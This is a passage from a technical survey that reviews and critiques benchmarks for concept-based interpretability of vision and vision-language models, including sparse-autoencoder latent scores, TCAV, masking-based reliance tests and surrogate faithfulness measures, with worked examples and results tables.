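Like a probe, a latent can match the labels by responding to something that usually appears with the concept. For "sports ball", the four photographs that most strongly activated one matched latent were all related to tennis, but one showed no ball. To detect such cases, Klotz and colleagues built two sets of matched pairs from CUB and COCO.

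For *synCUB*, Klotz and colleagues used the 33 species and 45 attributes of SUB, whose images do not show the same bird before and after a change. They gave an image editor, Flux2, a photograph of a bird, a second photograph showing the new attribute, and an instruction to change only that attribute. In one pair, a solid-coloured breast becomes spotted. For *synCOCO*, they used the editor to remove all objects of one kind from a scene, such as all the umbrellas. They did not add objects, because a car in place of a table, for example, would look unrealistic.

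| | synCUB | synCOCO |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs generated | 3,063 | 9,000 |
| Pairs kept | 2,933 | 2,534 |
| Attributes or objects changed | 43 | 79 |

A classifier flagged doubtful edits, and people reviewed them. For synCOCO, people checked every pair they kept and rejected 36% of those the classifier had passed, mostly because part of the object remained. For synCUB, they checked only the flagged pairs. In a later blind check, reviewers rejected 11% of a sample of unflagged synCUB pairs and 21% of flagged ones. The original review had removed only about 8% of the flagged pairs, so more than a tenth of the final synCUB pairs may be faulty.

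The *Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score* (TAPAScore) measures whether the matched latents respond to these edits. For each pair, take the group of latents matched to the added attribute, and let a be 1 if any of them is active before the edit and 0 otherwise. Let a′ be the same value after the edit, and let r and r′ be the values for the removed attribute. Then

TAPAScore = average of (a′ − a) − average of (r′ − r).

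Suppose 100 pairs change a solid breast to a striped one. The "striped" group switches on in 40 pairs and off in 5, so its average change is 0.35. The "solid" group switches off in 30 pairs and on in 10, so its average change is −0.20. The TAPAScore is 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.55. The maximum score is 2 on synCUB but 1 on synCOCO, where no concept is added, so scores on the two sets are not directly comparable.

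### Results for four kinds of SAE

Klotz and colleagues compared four SAE designs, trained on whole-image embeddings from CLIP and from DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text. A *TopK* SAE keeps the 32 strongest latents for each image, while a *BatchTopK* SAE keeps an average of 32 per image. A *JumpReLU* SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent. A *Matryoshka* SAE contains nested dictionaries, so its first few latents alone must roughly reconstruct the embedding.

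Groups chosen by FBMP matched the attributes better than single latents did in all four designs and on both datasets. But on CUB with CLIP, every SAE scored well below linear probes trained on the same embeddings, though the probes had the advantage of training on the labels. CLIP's embeddings therefore contain much more information about these attributes than single latents or groups of three capture.

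The effect of dictionary size depended on the design. The table describes the results with CLIP.

| Design | Size with the best matching on CUB | Response to edits on synCUB | Response to edits on synCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 512 | similar pattern to matching | falls in larger dictionaries |
| Matryoshka | 256 | similar pattern to matching | best at 2,048, but lower than the other designs |
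| TopK | 2,048 | peaks early, then falls sharply | falls in larger dictionaries |
| JumpReLU | 4,096 | roughly stable | falls only at 4,096 |

The TopK SAEs are the clearest case of latents matching labels well without responding well to edits. As their dictionaries grew towards 2,048 latents, they matched CUB's labels better, but their TAPAScore fell. This may be because narrower latents pick out particular species. A latent for cardinals would match "red belly" fairly well, but might stay active when an edit changes the belly's colour.

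Across all designs and sizes, matching scores and TAPAScore were positively correlated on synCUB. On synCOCO, the correlation was near zero for FBMP and negative for one-to-one matching. A high matching score therefore does not reliably indicate that the latents will respond to an edit.

Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size, but it is unclear from their experiments how widely this advice applies. The SAEs for CUB were trained on a dataset of fewer than 12,000 photographs, and larger BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries reconstructed test images worse, which suggests overfitting. With DINOv2, larger dictionaries reduced the response to edits much less, and on synCUB the Matryoshka SAEs kept improving as dictionary size increased.

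The fixed number of active latents may also contribute. If 32 of 4,096 latents are active on each image, the average latent is active on 0.8% of images, and three such latents cover at most 2.3%. For an attribute present in 10% of images, their recall can't exceed 23%, which limits F1 to 0.38. Individual latents can be active on far more images than average, but the limit falls as the dictionary grows.

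Klotz and colleagues also checked whether edits disturbed latents that should have stayed the same. Groups of latents matched to unedited attributes switched on or off in 12% of cases on synCOCO and 21% on synCUB, which they consider low. Random switching in both directions would cancel out in the TAPAScore, so it can't explain a high score. But a rate of 21% means that either the latents are not very selective or the edits changed more than they should have.

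Some mismatches came from the noisy original CUB labels that Klotz and colleagues used. One bird, for example, had a visibly striped breast but no label for it. Other mismatches came from the latents. Those matched to "orange upperparts" were active on birds with orange underparts, so they represented the colour but not its location. None of the top four images for "purple underparts", a rare attribute, showed it.

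### Collages and labelled parts

A simpler way to get labels that are certain to be correct is to compose images from known objects. For *Archetypal SAE* (2025), Fel, Lubana and colleagues made twelve datasets of 2,000 collages. Each collage showed four objects from a fixed pool of between 9 and 20, such as different types of gem. They trained an SAE on a vision model's embeddings of the collages, with as many latents as there were objects. For each object, they then chose the latent and activation threshold that best predicted its presence. The score is the accuracy of these predictions.

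| Method | DINOv2 | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|
| K-means clustering | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| TopK SAE | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Archetypal SAE | 0.95 | 0.96 |

An *Archetypal SAE* requires every dictionary entry to be a weighted average of real embeddings, which prevents entries from pointing in directions that no image has. It found the objects far more accurately than the other methods.

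The other methods' scores are less impressive than they look, because a latent that is never active also scores well. With nine objects in the pool, each object is absent from five ninths of the collages, so such a latent has an accuracy of 0.56. With 20 objects, its accuracy is 0.80. If the twelve pools range from 9 to 20 objects in steps of one, this baseline averages 0.71, only about 0.1 below the TopK SAE on DINOv2.

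Giving the SAE one latent per object also leaves little room for feature splitting, a major problem in larger dictionaries. Klotz and colleagues add that collages are too visually simple for evaluating larger SAEs.

Datasets with outlined parts and regions allow a test on ordinary photographs. Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, trained a Matryoshka SAE with 8,192 latents on CLIP's patch embeddings, after smoothing them so that similar patches had similar embeddings. They compared the latents with human outlines of object parts in PartImageNet, and of objects and background materials in COCO-Stuff, using three scores:

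- *Locality* takes the latent with the highest IoU for each label in each image, then averages.
- *Consistency* requires the same latent for a label in every image. An image that contains only the label or only an active latent counts as zero.
- *Impurity* is the entropy of a latent's activation over the labels in an image, including "background". It is zero if all the activation falls on one label.

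Locality was 44.3% on PartImageNet and 44.5% on COCO-Stuff, while consistency was only 15.3% and 13.1%. Some latent usually fits a labelled region moderately well, but the best-fitting latent often changes from one image to the next. Splitting would produce this pattern, because a latent that responds only to dogs' heads fits "head" well in pictures of dogs and scores zero on every other head. Chance also raises locality, because each image allows a new choice among thousands of latents. Wittenmayer and colleagues do not subtract the score of an untrained SAE to correct for this.

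Impurity on PartImageNet was 0.333. If impurity is computed with natural logarithms, a latent that puts 90% of its activation on one label and 10% on another would score about the same. But a latent that is active only on the unlabelled background has a perfect impurity of zero, so a low value does not mean the latent represents a labelled part.

These scores barely changed with dictionary size. With 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 latents, consistency was 15.8%, 15.3% and 15.7% on PartImageNet and rose slightly on COCO-Stuff. Wittenmayer and colleagues trained on CC12M, a web-scale collection of captioned images, so the near-constant scores support the idea that the small training sets contributed to the declines Klotz and colleagues found.

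In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) trained SAEs inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a VLM that generates text, and found the best-fitting latent for image regions. At layer 15, the average IoU was 0.516 for an ordinary SAE and 0.594 for one whose training encouraged each latent to cover a whole group of neighbouring, related patches. Because this training directly rewards latents for filling regions, the higher overlap is weaker evidence that they represent the right concepts.

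### Similar images instead of labels

The *monosemanticity score* needs no concept labels. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* to measure whether the images that activate a latent resemble each other. They scale the latent's activations to run from 0 to 1 and compute the similarity s of every two images with a separate encoder, usually DINOv2. The score is the average similarity, weighted by activation:

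MS = Σ aₙ aₘ sₙₘ / Σ aₙ aₘ,

where aₙ and aₘ are the activations on images n and m, and both sums run over all pairs of different images. (The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead, but then a latent active on few images could never score close to 1, as many do.) Suppose three images have activations of 1, 0.8 and 0.1. The first two have a similarity of 0.9, the first and third 0.2, and the second and third 0.1. The weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.08, and the score is 0.76.

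The score agrees fairly well with human judgement. Pach and colleagues showed people the 16 top images for each of two latents or neurons and asked which set was more focused on one thing. Across 1,000 comparisons, the majority chose the one with the higher score 79% of the time. Agreement was 56% when the scores differed by less than 0.1 and over 90% when they differed by more than 0.5.

In the last layer of CLIP, the best original neuron scored 0.01. The best latent of a BatchTopK SAE scored 0.57 when the SAE had as many latents as the layer had neurons, and 1.00 when it had 64 times as many. Part of this gap comes from how often neurons and latents are active. After scaling, a neuron has a positive value on almost every image, so its score is close to the average similarity of any two images. A latent that is active on only two images scores the similarity of those two, which is 1 if they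 are near-duplicates. The average score also fell from 0.37 to 0.07 when Pach and colleagues raised the number of active latents per image from 1 to 50.

The average also depends on the encoder used to measure similarity. With DINOv2, it was 0.01 for the original neurons and 0.23 for a Matryoshka SAE. With CLIP, the averages were 0.48 and 0.62.

Similarity between whole images is also a poor test for some concepts. A latent that is active on anything red would include cars, apples and cardinals among its images, so it would get a low score even though it represents a single concept. A latent for close-up photos of koalas would score very high.

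Klotz and colleagues tested whether this score and others could distinguish trained SAEs from an untrained one and from random activations. The monosemanticity score, averaged over all latents, differed little between them on either dataset. A related score, based on a predictor trained to link latents to attributes, separated them on COCO but not on CUB. CKNNA, which compares each image's nearest neighbours before and after encoding, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones, plausibly because random projections tend to preserve distances. The MATCHScore dropped clearly without training, and the TAPAScore fell almost to zero.

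Images that strongly activate a random direction in CLIP's space can also resemble each other, even if the SAE is untrained. This is a serious problem for using average monosemanticity to rank whole SAEs, though Pach and colleagues designed the score for single latents.

### Checking a latent's name

Another approach is to name each latent and test the name. Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, examined 5,000 latents of an SAE in LLaVA-NeXT. They gave a larger model the five images and five texts that most activated each latent, and the model proposed a name if they had something in common. This gave 2,291 latents a textual name, 470 a visual one and 132 a name that fitted both, and left 2,107 without one.

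Lanza and colleagues checked the visual names by using CLIP to compare each latent's images with all the proposed names. The latent's assigned name ranked first in 45% of cases and in the top five in 79%. An earlier method scored 15% and 31%, but it produced more than twice as many visual names, so each was ranked against more alternatives. The check also reuses the images that were used to produce the name, and it depends on how well CLIP represents the concept.

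*CoSy* tests a neuron's name on new images. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) developed it for neurons in vision models, but it needs only activations, so it could also test the names of latents. A text-to-image model generates pictures from the name, for example 50 pictures of a submarine. The main score is the AUROC of the neuron's activation for separating these pictures from control photographs. A second score is the difference between the neuron's average activations on the two sets, divided by the standard deviation on the control photographs.

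Kopf and colleagues first tried CoSy on output neurons, whose correct names are the classes they stand for. On four networks, correct names had an average AUROC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random names between 0.44 and 0.49. They then used CoSy to compare three methods that name neurons inside a network.

| Network | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
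| DINO ViT-S/8 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

INVERT chooses names by their AUROC on labelled images, which may give it an advantage here. MILAN writes free-form descriptions such as "white areas", which are hard to turn into pictures, so its low scores may be partly due to the image generator.

A high CoSy score shows that pictures of the named thing activate the neuron, but it doesn't rule out that other things do too. A neuron for all animals could get an almost perfect score under the name "dog", because the control photographs may include few animals. Generated pictures also include typical surroundings. If most pictures of a "tennis ball" show a court, a neuron for courts would score well under that name. Matched pairs like those in synCOCO are a better test for such cases.

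Some methods avoid the matching problem by starting with named concepts. GRACE, which Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) present in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, describes each embedding as a mixture of concepts from a fixed vocabulary, so every component has a name before training begins. The names still need testing, since SpLiCE gave many zero weights to concepts that were present. A fixed vocabulary also excludes concepts that nobody thought to include.

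### Latents that match no label

A common objection to scoring SAEs on labelled concepts is that a latent without a match may represent a real concept that nobody annotated. Finding such concepts is one of the main reasons to train an SAE instead of a probe. In DINOv2, Fel and colleagues found one latent active on the shadows of dogs, another on the edges of petals, and a third on barbers but not on their clients. No standard concept suite has labels for these. Klotz and colleagues suspect that some of their unmatched latents represent backgrounds or low-level features.

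Human ratings support the objection. Wittenmayer and colleagues showed people the top five images for about 900 latents, with the active regions highlighted. The raters judged more than half of the latents mostly or completely consistent, even though few latents closely followed a labelled part across images. However, the top five images are a favourable sample, because a latent that looks consistent in them can still respond to many other things at lower activations.

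How much the objection matters depends on what a score averages over. The MATCHScore averages over attributes, so latents that match no label do not directly lower an SAE's score. A low score means that the SAE lacks a good match for the labelled attributes. The remaining latents may still be meaningful, so it would be a mistake to report the share of latents with a match as the share that can be interpreted.

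Unlabelled concepts can still lower the MATCHScore indirectly in two ways. First, if a latent for stripes is active on a bird whose stripes are unlabelled, the activation counts as a false alarm. Second, Klotz and colleagues limit the number of active latents to 32 because a CUB photograph has about that many attributes on average, so every active latent that represents a branch or the lighting leaves one fewer for the bird.

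The objection could also be used to excuse any failure if nobody tested the unmatched latents. One test is to write down what such a latent seems to represent, then ask people to label whether new images fit that description, without showing them the activations. The latent's F1 on those labels would be as meaningful as its F1 for any attribute in CUB. The new images should cover the full range of activations, because the top-activating images alone don't include the cases the latent misses.

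Retraining the SAE with a different random seed is an easier check, since a latent that disappears may be an accident of one training run. Fel and colleagues paired each dictionary entry from one run with its closest counterpart in another. For TopK SAEs on DINOv2, the average cosine similarity was only 0.54. They interpreted this as roughly half the concepts recurring and the rest being replaced, though moderate changes in all of them would give the same average. A relaxed version of the Archetypal SAE reached 0.93, but its entries must stay close to averages of the same data in every run, so some of that agreement comes from the design.

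## Testing whether a model uses a concept

Two networks can receive the same labelled pictures and rely on different concepts. In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) used noisy images of bars that were red or green and vertical or horizontal. They trained one network to classify the bars by orientation and another to classify them by colour. Colour and orientation were independent, so colour did not help predict orientation. The label "red" describes a picture equally well whichever network receives it, so the label can't show which network uses colour.

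The orientation network still encoded colour well enough to yield concept vectors for it. The TCAV score for colour was statistically significant in two of the network's three layers. Steps along the colour vector changed the output less than steps along the orientation vector, but the score measures how often a step raises the output, not by how much.

Researchers can get a reference answer on whether a model relies on a concept in three ways. They can train a model on a cue they control, remove the concept from an image and measure the change in the output, or check whether an explanation is enough to reproduce the model's outputs.

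### Training a model on a known cue

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) created a dataset called BAM by cutting objects out of COCO photographs and pasting them into photographs of scenes. Each of ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, appears in each of ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, with 1,000 images per combination. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, then removed either the object or the scene from the test images. The table shows accuracy in per cent, where guessing would give 10%.

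| Test images | Object network | Scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object and scene | 91.1 | 94.0 |
| Scene without the object | 9.7 | 95.5 |
| Object on a grey background | 93.1 | 9.8 |

A dog therefore matters more to the object network than to the scene network, although the experiment doesn't show exactly how much it matters to either. Yang and Kim score an explanation method by how much the importance it assigns to the object differs between the two networks. TCAV had the largest difference, closely followed by Grad-CAM, which makes heat maps from gradients. Some other heat-map methods outlined the dog for both networks.

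A second test varied how useful dogs were for identifying a scene. Yang and Kim trained ten scene networks, with dogs in every image of one scene class for the first network, two classes for the second, and so on up to all ten. Bamboo forests always had dogs, so a dog identified the class when no other scene had them and was useless when every scene did. Removing the dogs lowered accuracy on bamboo forests by 14 to 21 points when up to six classes had dogs, and by at most 2 points when seven or more did. These drops, which serve as the reference, therefore show only about two levels of reliance across the ten networks. TCAV followed the drops most closely.

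TCAV did less well when Schrouff and colleagues tested it on BAM with other networks. An irrelevant concept should score about 0.5, because a step along its vector should raise the output about as often as lower it. Instead, irrelevant concepts usually scored close to 0 or 1, and retraining the vector on resampled images could flip the score from one to the other.

The last layer shows how this can happen. If the output is a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, its gradient w is the same for every image, and so is w · v. The TCAV score is then 1 if w · v is positive and 0 if it is negative, even if its value is only 0.001. Schrouff and colleagues propose a score that takes size into account. In one version, it is the change in the output after subtracting a fixed amount λ of the concept vector from the embedding z:

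h_k(z) − h_k(z − λv).

On both the bars and BAM, this approach gave irrelevant concepts scores near zero and relevant ones positive scores.

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues also planted cues in datasets to test other kinds of explanation, namely saliency maps, attention and written rationales. Yang and Kim argue for such tests on the grounds that a method that fails an easy case will probably fail harder ones too. But a method that passes on a network trained for the test may still fail on a large VLM.

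### Removing parts of a synthetic bird

One can find out what an existing model uses by removing a concept from its input. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) made this possible with rendered images of 50 invented bird species. Each bird has a beak, eyes, feet, a tail and wings attached to the same neutral body. The 50 species are a random sample of the 2,592 possible combinations of part designs.

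To measure how much a network depends on a tail, they render the same scene without it and record how far the network's score for the species falls. Repeating this for each part gives a reference ranking. They then rank the parts by the importance that an explanation gives them, for example by adding up a heat map inside each part, and compute

(1 + ρ) / 2,

where ρ is the Spearman rank correlation between the two rankings. The result is 1 if the order is the same, 0 if it is reversed, and about 0.5 if the rankings are unrelated. Across 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods, ranking was a weakness of every method, although many identified the important parts fairly well.

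Removing a feature to measure its importance can mislead when other features provide the same information. In *Do Explanations Explain*, Khakzar (2022) considers repeated features, each of which is enough for a certain output. Removing any one of them doesn't change the output, so each gets an importance of zero, even though equal shares might be more sensible.

FunnyBirds has this kind of redundancy. Its 50 species are drawn at random from 2,592 combinations, so about 86% of them should be identifiable without their tails and 96% without their eyes. A perfect classifier would give the same answer for most of these birds whichever single part was missing, so the reference would assign almost no importance to any part. Real networks' scores may still change slightly, but a ranking based on such small changes is unreliable, which may partly explain why the methods ranked parts so poorly. Hesse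 and colleagues also remove together all the parts that an explanation marks as important, and redundancy affects this test less.

### Hiding concepts in photographs

A photograph can't be rendered again without a beak, so researchers cover the concept instead. Tokas and colleagues built a reference for reliance this way. For a concept c and a class y, they took 100 images x showing the concept and blacked out its region in each to make a covered image x̃. The reference is the average fall in the predicted probability of the class:

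R(c, y) = average of [p_y(x) − p_y(x̃)].

If covering the mouth lowers the probability of "male" from 0.80 to 0.65, that image contributes 0.15 to the average.

On CelebA, the classes were "attractive" and "male", and people had outlined the regions for 26 concepts. On COCO-Stuff, there were 20 classes and 103 concepts from the Broden crops (143 according to an appendix), with regions outlined by other models. Tokas and colleagues used this reference to compare TCAV, post-hoc bottlenecks and a method of their own. Each bottleneck learns to imitate the classifier, and its final weights serve as importances. The new method, *Hide and Seek*, requires no concept labels and no access to the classifier's weights:

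1. Use SigLIP to find the 50 images that best match the concept's name.
2. In each image, select the patches that match the name unusually well, about 7% of them.
3. Hide these patches in seven ways, such as with blur, black or noise. Keep the version for which the change in SigLIP's image embedding is closest in direction to the concept vector.
4. Average the fall in the classifier's output, and divide by the standard deviation across images.

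The table shows the rank correlation of each method's importances with the reference, for three classifiers on each dataset.

| Method | CelebA: ResNet-18 | CelebA: ViT | CelebA: ConvNeXt | COCO-Stuff: ResNet-18 | COCO-Stuff: ViT | COCO-Stuff: ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | 0.319 | 0.213 | 0.192 | 0.030 | 0.085 | 0.117 |
| Bottleneck with ResNet-18 | 0.180 | 0.164 | 0.258 | 0.058 | 0.018 | 0.059 |
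| Bottleneck with CLIP | 0.149 | 0.142 | 0.201 | 0.168 | 0.199 | 0.214 |
| Bottleneck with SigLIP | 0.208 | 0.197 | 0.291 | 0.163 | 0.211 | 0.214 |
| Hide and Seek | 0.615 | 0.507 | 0.421 | 0.315 | 0.342 | 0.257 |

Hide and Seek came first in every column, but its correlations on COCO-Stuff were low. Its lead also depends on the encoder. With CLIP instead of SigLIP, and the concept vectors processed the same way, its correlation for ResNet-18 on CelebA was 0.237, below TCAV's. Tokas and colleagues chose the encoder and several other settings by comparing results on this reference, which gives their method an advantage.

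A more basic objection is that the reference resembles the winning method. Both hide a region and measure the fall in the output, so they share side effects. For example, covering a larger area may lower the output more, whatever the area contains. TCAV and the bottlenecks don't hide anything, so they can't benefit from this similarity. One could answer that reliance on a concept means the effect of removing it, so a method that estimates this effect should win. The comparison would then measure how well each method predicts the effect of a black mask.

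Tokas and colleagues acknowledge the objection and respond with an experiment that uses a planted cue instead of masks. They trained 11 classifiers, each with a block of colour added to a different share of the training images, from 0% to 100%. The block was always in the same position, and each class had its own colour. The more common the blocks are, the more a classifier can rely on them instead of the picture, so the average importance of the real concepts should fall.

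The paper compares this average with a measure of how much the classifier relies on the picture. It describes the measure both as accuracy on images without blocks and as the gap between that accuracy and accuracy on images with blocks at the training rate. Both versions should fall as the classifier relies more on the blocks, so a good method's average should correlate positively with either one.

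| Method | COCO-Stuff | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV | −0.42 | 0.27 |
| Bottleneck with ResNet-18 | −0.28 | −0.84 |
| Bottleneck with CLIP | −0.62 | 0.71 |
| Bottleneck with SigLIP | −0.63 | 0.66 |
| Hide and Seek | 0.82 | 0.85 |

Only Hide and Seek had a strong positive correlation on both datasets. This is good evidence that its success is not just due to the masks in the reference, but it answers only part of the objection. The experiment tests only whether the average importance falls, while the main comparison measured whether the method ranks the concepts correctly. The block was also not among the concepts, so no method had to identify it as the cue.

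### What a mask adds to an image

A black patch over the mouth hides the smile, but the classifier was probably trained on few faces with such patches, so its output may change because the image is unusual. Suppose covering the mouth lowers the probability of "male" by 0.15, and covering an equally large area of cheek lowers it by 0.10. Most of the drop then comes from covering part of the face, not from hiding the smile. The patch also hides anything else in the same place, such as lipstick.

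The choice of fill also affects the result. Filling a region with black removes the colour of blond hair but barely changes the colour of black hair. Hide and Seek can use white instead. The reference always uses black, so it may understate how much a model relies on dark features. Blurring looks more natural but keeps most of a region's average colour.

Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, consider removal tests unreliable because it is unclear how to delete one concept completely without affecting others, and because the result may be unlike anything in the training data. A highly non-linear network can behave unpredictably on such inputs. They cite an attack in which researchers changed a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs to hide its dependence on undesirable features in realistic ones. Removing a concept from an embedding raises the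 same concern, since the resulting embedding may not be one that any real image would produce.

Hesse and colleagues avoid the problem by including birds with missing parts in the training images. They label each of these birds with equal weight on every species that has all its remaining parts. This works for networks trained on FunnyBirds, but retraining an existing VLM on masked images would produce a different model from the one under study. BAM partly avoids the problem because removing a pasted object restores the original photograph.

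Edited image pairs, such as those in synCOCO, are a promising alternative for testing an existing VLM. The TAPAScore uses them only to test latents, but one could also give both images in a pair to a VLM and compare its answers.

### Reproducing the model's outputs

Kumar and Ahuja prefer a test that leaves the image unchanged. If an explanation captures how a model reaches its output, it should be possible to work out the output from the explanation. Their measure, *Surrogate Faithfulness* (SURF), does this with a simple formula called a *surrogate*. It applies to methods that discover concept vectors without labels and give each vector an importance for a class. The surrogate's score for class i is

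ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ cᵢₖ,

where cᵢₖ is how strongly concept k is present in the embedding and αᵢₖ is its importance. If two concepts have strengths of 2 and 1 and importances of 0.5 and 3, the predicted score is 4. If the model's own score is 4.5, the error is 0.5. SURF averages this error over all classes. It also converts both sets of scores to probabilities and takes half the sum of the absolute differences, which ranges from 0 to 1.

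The model's last layer has the same form. Apart from a constant, it computes

yᵢ = wᵢ · h = ‖wᵢ‖ (vᵢ · h),

where h is the embedding and vᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length 1. An explanation with the single concept vᵢ and importance ‖wᵢ‖ therefore reproduces the output exactly. Kumar and Ahuja used this perfect explanation to test SURF and two earlier measures. They first replaced the importances with random numbers, then the vectors as well. The error should rise each time. The table shows the error in the probabilities.

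| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |
| ICE's measure | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP's measure | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |

Only SURF passed the test. ICE's measure rebuilds the embedding from the concepts and applies the model's own last layer, so the concepts' importances have no effect on the score. ConceptSHAP's measure, which trains a network with a million parameters to rebuild the embedding, gave the random explanation a much better score than the perfect one.

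Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven methods for discovering concepts, with five concepts per class, on a ResNet-50 trained to recognise 101 kinds of object.

| Method | Error in probabilities | Same top class as the model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2 |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7 |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4 |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9 |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3 |
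| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2 |

CRAFT and ConceptSHAP had about the same error in probabilities as the fully random explanation (0.883), and CDISCO did worse. But the surrogate for CRAFT usually agreed with the model on the top class. The scale of the importances may partly explain such gaps between error and agreement. Doubling every importance would double every predicted score without changing the order of the importances, and the importances from some of these methods, including CRAFT and ConceptSHAP, were not designed as weights for this sum. A high error therefore shows that a person can't calculate the output with this formula, but the ranking of the concepts may still be right.

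SURF works only at the last layer, where the output is a linear function of the embedding. CLIP's zero-shot scores are also linear in the image embedding, so the same formula could apply to them, but not to the middle layers of a VLM that generates text. SURF also doesn't test whether concepts are named correctly, since the perfect explanation would have zero error even if its vectors had the wrong names.

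A concept bottleneck also predicts the output from concept scores, but its last layer can learn to compensate for meaningless concepts. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* proves this for a simple case. Suppose an embedding consists of two numbers, a and b, and two random "concepts" have the values a + b and a − b. Half their sum is a and half their difference is b, so the last layer can recover the embedding and classify as well as the original model. In general, if the embeddings lie in a flat subspace with m dimensions, m random concepts are enough to recover them. On the image dataset CIFAR-100, post-hoc bottlenecks with meaningful concepts were only slightly more accurate than those with the same number of random concepts.

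The study calls a bottleneck faithful if its concept scores match the true labels. This tests whether the scores align with the concepts, not whether the model relies on them. The study measured this on Elements, a synthetic dataset where an object's shape, colour and texture determine its class. It used both the trained last layer and a fixed rule that gives the right class whenever the concepts are right. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

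| Labels used to learn the concepts | Concepts | Class: trained layer | Class: fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of image | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| True labels, very different images | 77 | 100 | 21 |
| True labels, 25% changed at random | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| CLIP's labels | 56 | 99 | 54 |
| DINOv3's labels | 58 | 100 | 78 |
| Grounding DINO's labels | 85 | 100 | 4 |

None of the failures showed up when the trained layer was used. With Grounding DINO's labels, the fixed rule was barely better than guessing among the 36 classes, even though 85% of the concept predictions were correct. Concept accuracy can be high here because any one object lacks most of the concepts, so predicting that a concept is absent is usually correct.

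Random mistakes in the labels did little harm. If a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, the average label is 0.75 for images with the concept and 0.25 for those without it, so a cut-off of 0.5 still separates the two groups. Systematic mistakes are worse. If a labelling model marks "boat" wherever there is water, the bottleneck learns to do the same.

The loss from training on different images is easier to predict. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the images used to learn the concepts from the task's images. The more accurate this classifier was, the more errors there were in predicting the concepts on the task's images, with a correlation above 0.9. This check needs no concept labels for the task, so researchers could also use it to detect when a dataset is unsuitable for concepts learned from Broden.

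People can also take the place of the surrogate. Schrouff and colleagues asked 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners to predict whether a network would classify each of 40 images as a zebra. Participants were right 69% of the time without an explanation, 65% when shown the importance of each concept for the class as a whole, and 82% when also shown scores for the individual image. But they may have inferred the answer just from the size of the image scores. In one example, every concept had a score of zero for a cross between a donkey and a zebra, which the network did not classify as a zebra.

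### Reliance in vision-language models

Hide and Seek needs only a model's outputs, so Tokas and colleagues could apply it to ten captioning models, including LLaVA and GPT-4o. They hid objects in photographs of people and measured how this changed the difference between the probabilities of male words, such as "he", and female words. For each model, they listed the 20 of 79 objects that most favoured male words and the 20 that most favoured female words. Ties were on the male list for nine models, and cakes were on the female list for seven. Carrots were on the female list for six, but one or two objects would reach six lists by chance, so this is weak evidence. The study also had no separate reference for checking which of these results were correct.

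Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, tested their method on known cues before applying it. Visual concept ranking searches for reliance on thousands of concepts at once:

1. A CLIP model scores every image for each word in a long list, such as the 20,000 most common English words.
2. A linear regression predicts each word's scores from the VLM's embeddings at the last position of the prompt. Its weights are the concept vector.
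3. As in TCAV, the gradient shows how a small step along the vector changes the output, here the log-probability of an answer such as "malignant". The method averages the size of this change instead of counting how often it is positive.
4. Repeating the process on resampled images shows which concepts have a significant effect, after a correction for the number of words.

To validate the method, Janizek and colleagues fine-tuned OpenFlamingo-4B, an open VLM, on simple drawings with pairs of features such as squares and circles. They varied how strongly each feature predicted the answer "positive". On balanced test images, they measured how much each feature's presence raised the probability of this answer. The concept scores correlated with these effects at 0.53 over all eight pairs and above 0.6 for six of them. The method failed on left versus right and top versus bottom.

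For two of the six successful pairs, the expected names did not give significant results. Janizek and colleagues replaced them with names from the top of the ranking, such as "loops" for empty shapes. This probably makes the method look better than it would if users had to choose the names in advance.

Another experiment tested whether visual concept ranking could distinguish features a model relies on from features that only correlate with its outputs. During training, one feature always appeared with the label "positive" and another mostly with "negative". In the test images, the second feature appeared mostly with "positive". Visual concept ranking correctly gave the second feature a negative effect in 92% of 60 cases, compared with 18% for a baseline that only correlated CLIP's scores with the model's outputs. Part of the difference may come from the choice of features, because many were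 opposites. If the vector for "green" points away from the vector for "red", a positive effect for one tends to make the other's effect negative.

Janizek and colleagues then asked OpenFlamingo models whether skin lesions were benign or malignant. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the vectors for "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (small bleeds under the skin) raised the probability of "malignant". The images that scored highest on these vectors showed blue or purple ink, which dermatologists use to mark lesions for biopsy. The vectors therefore revealed a shortcut, but their labels were wrong, and someone had to look at the images to recognise the ink.

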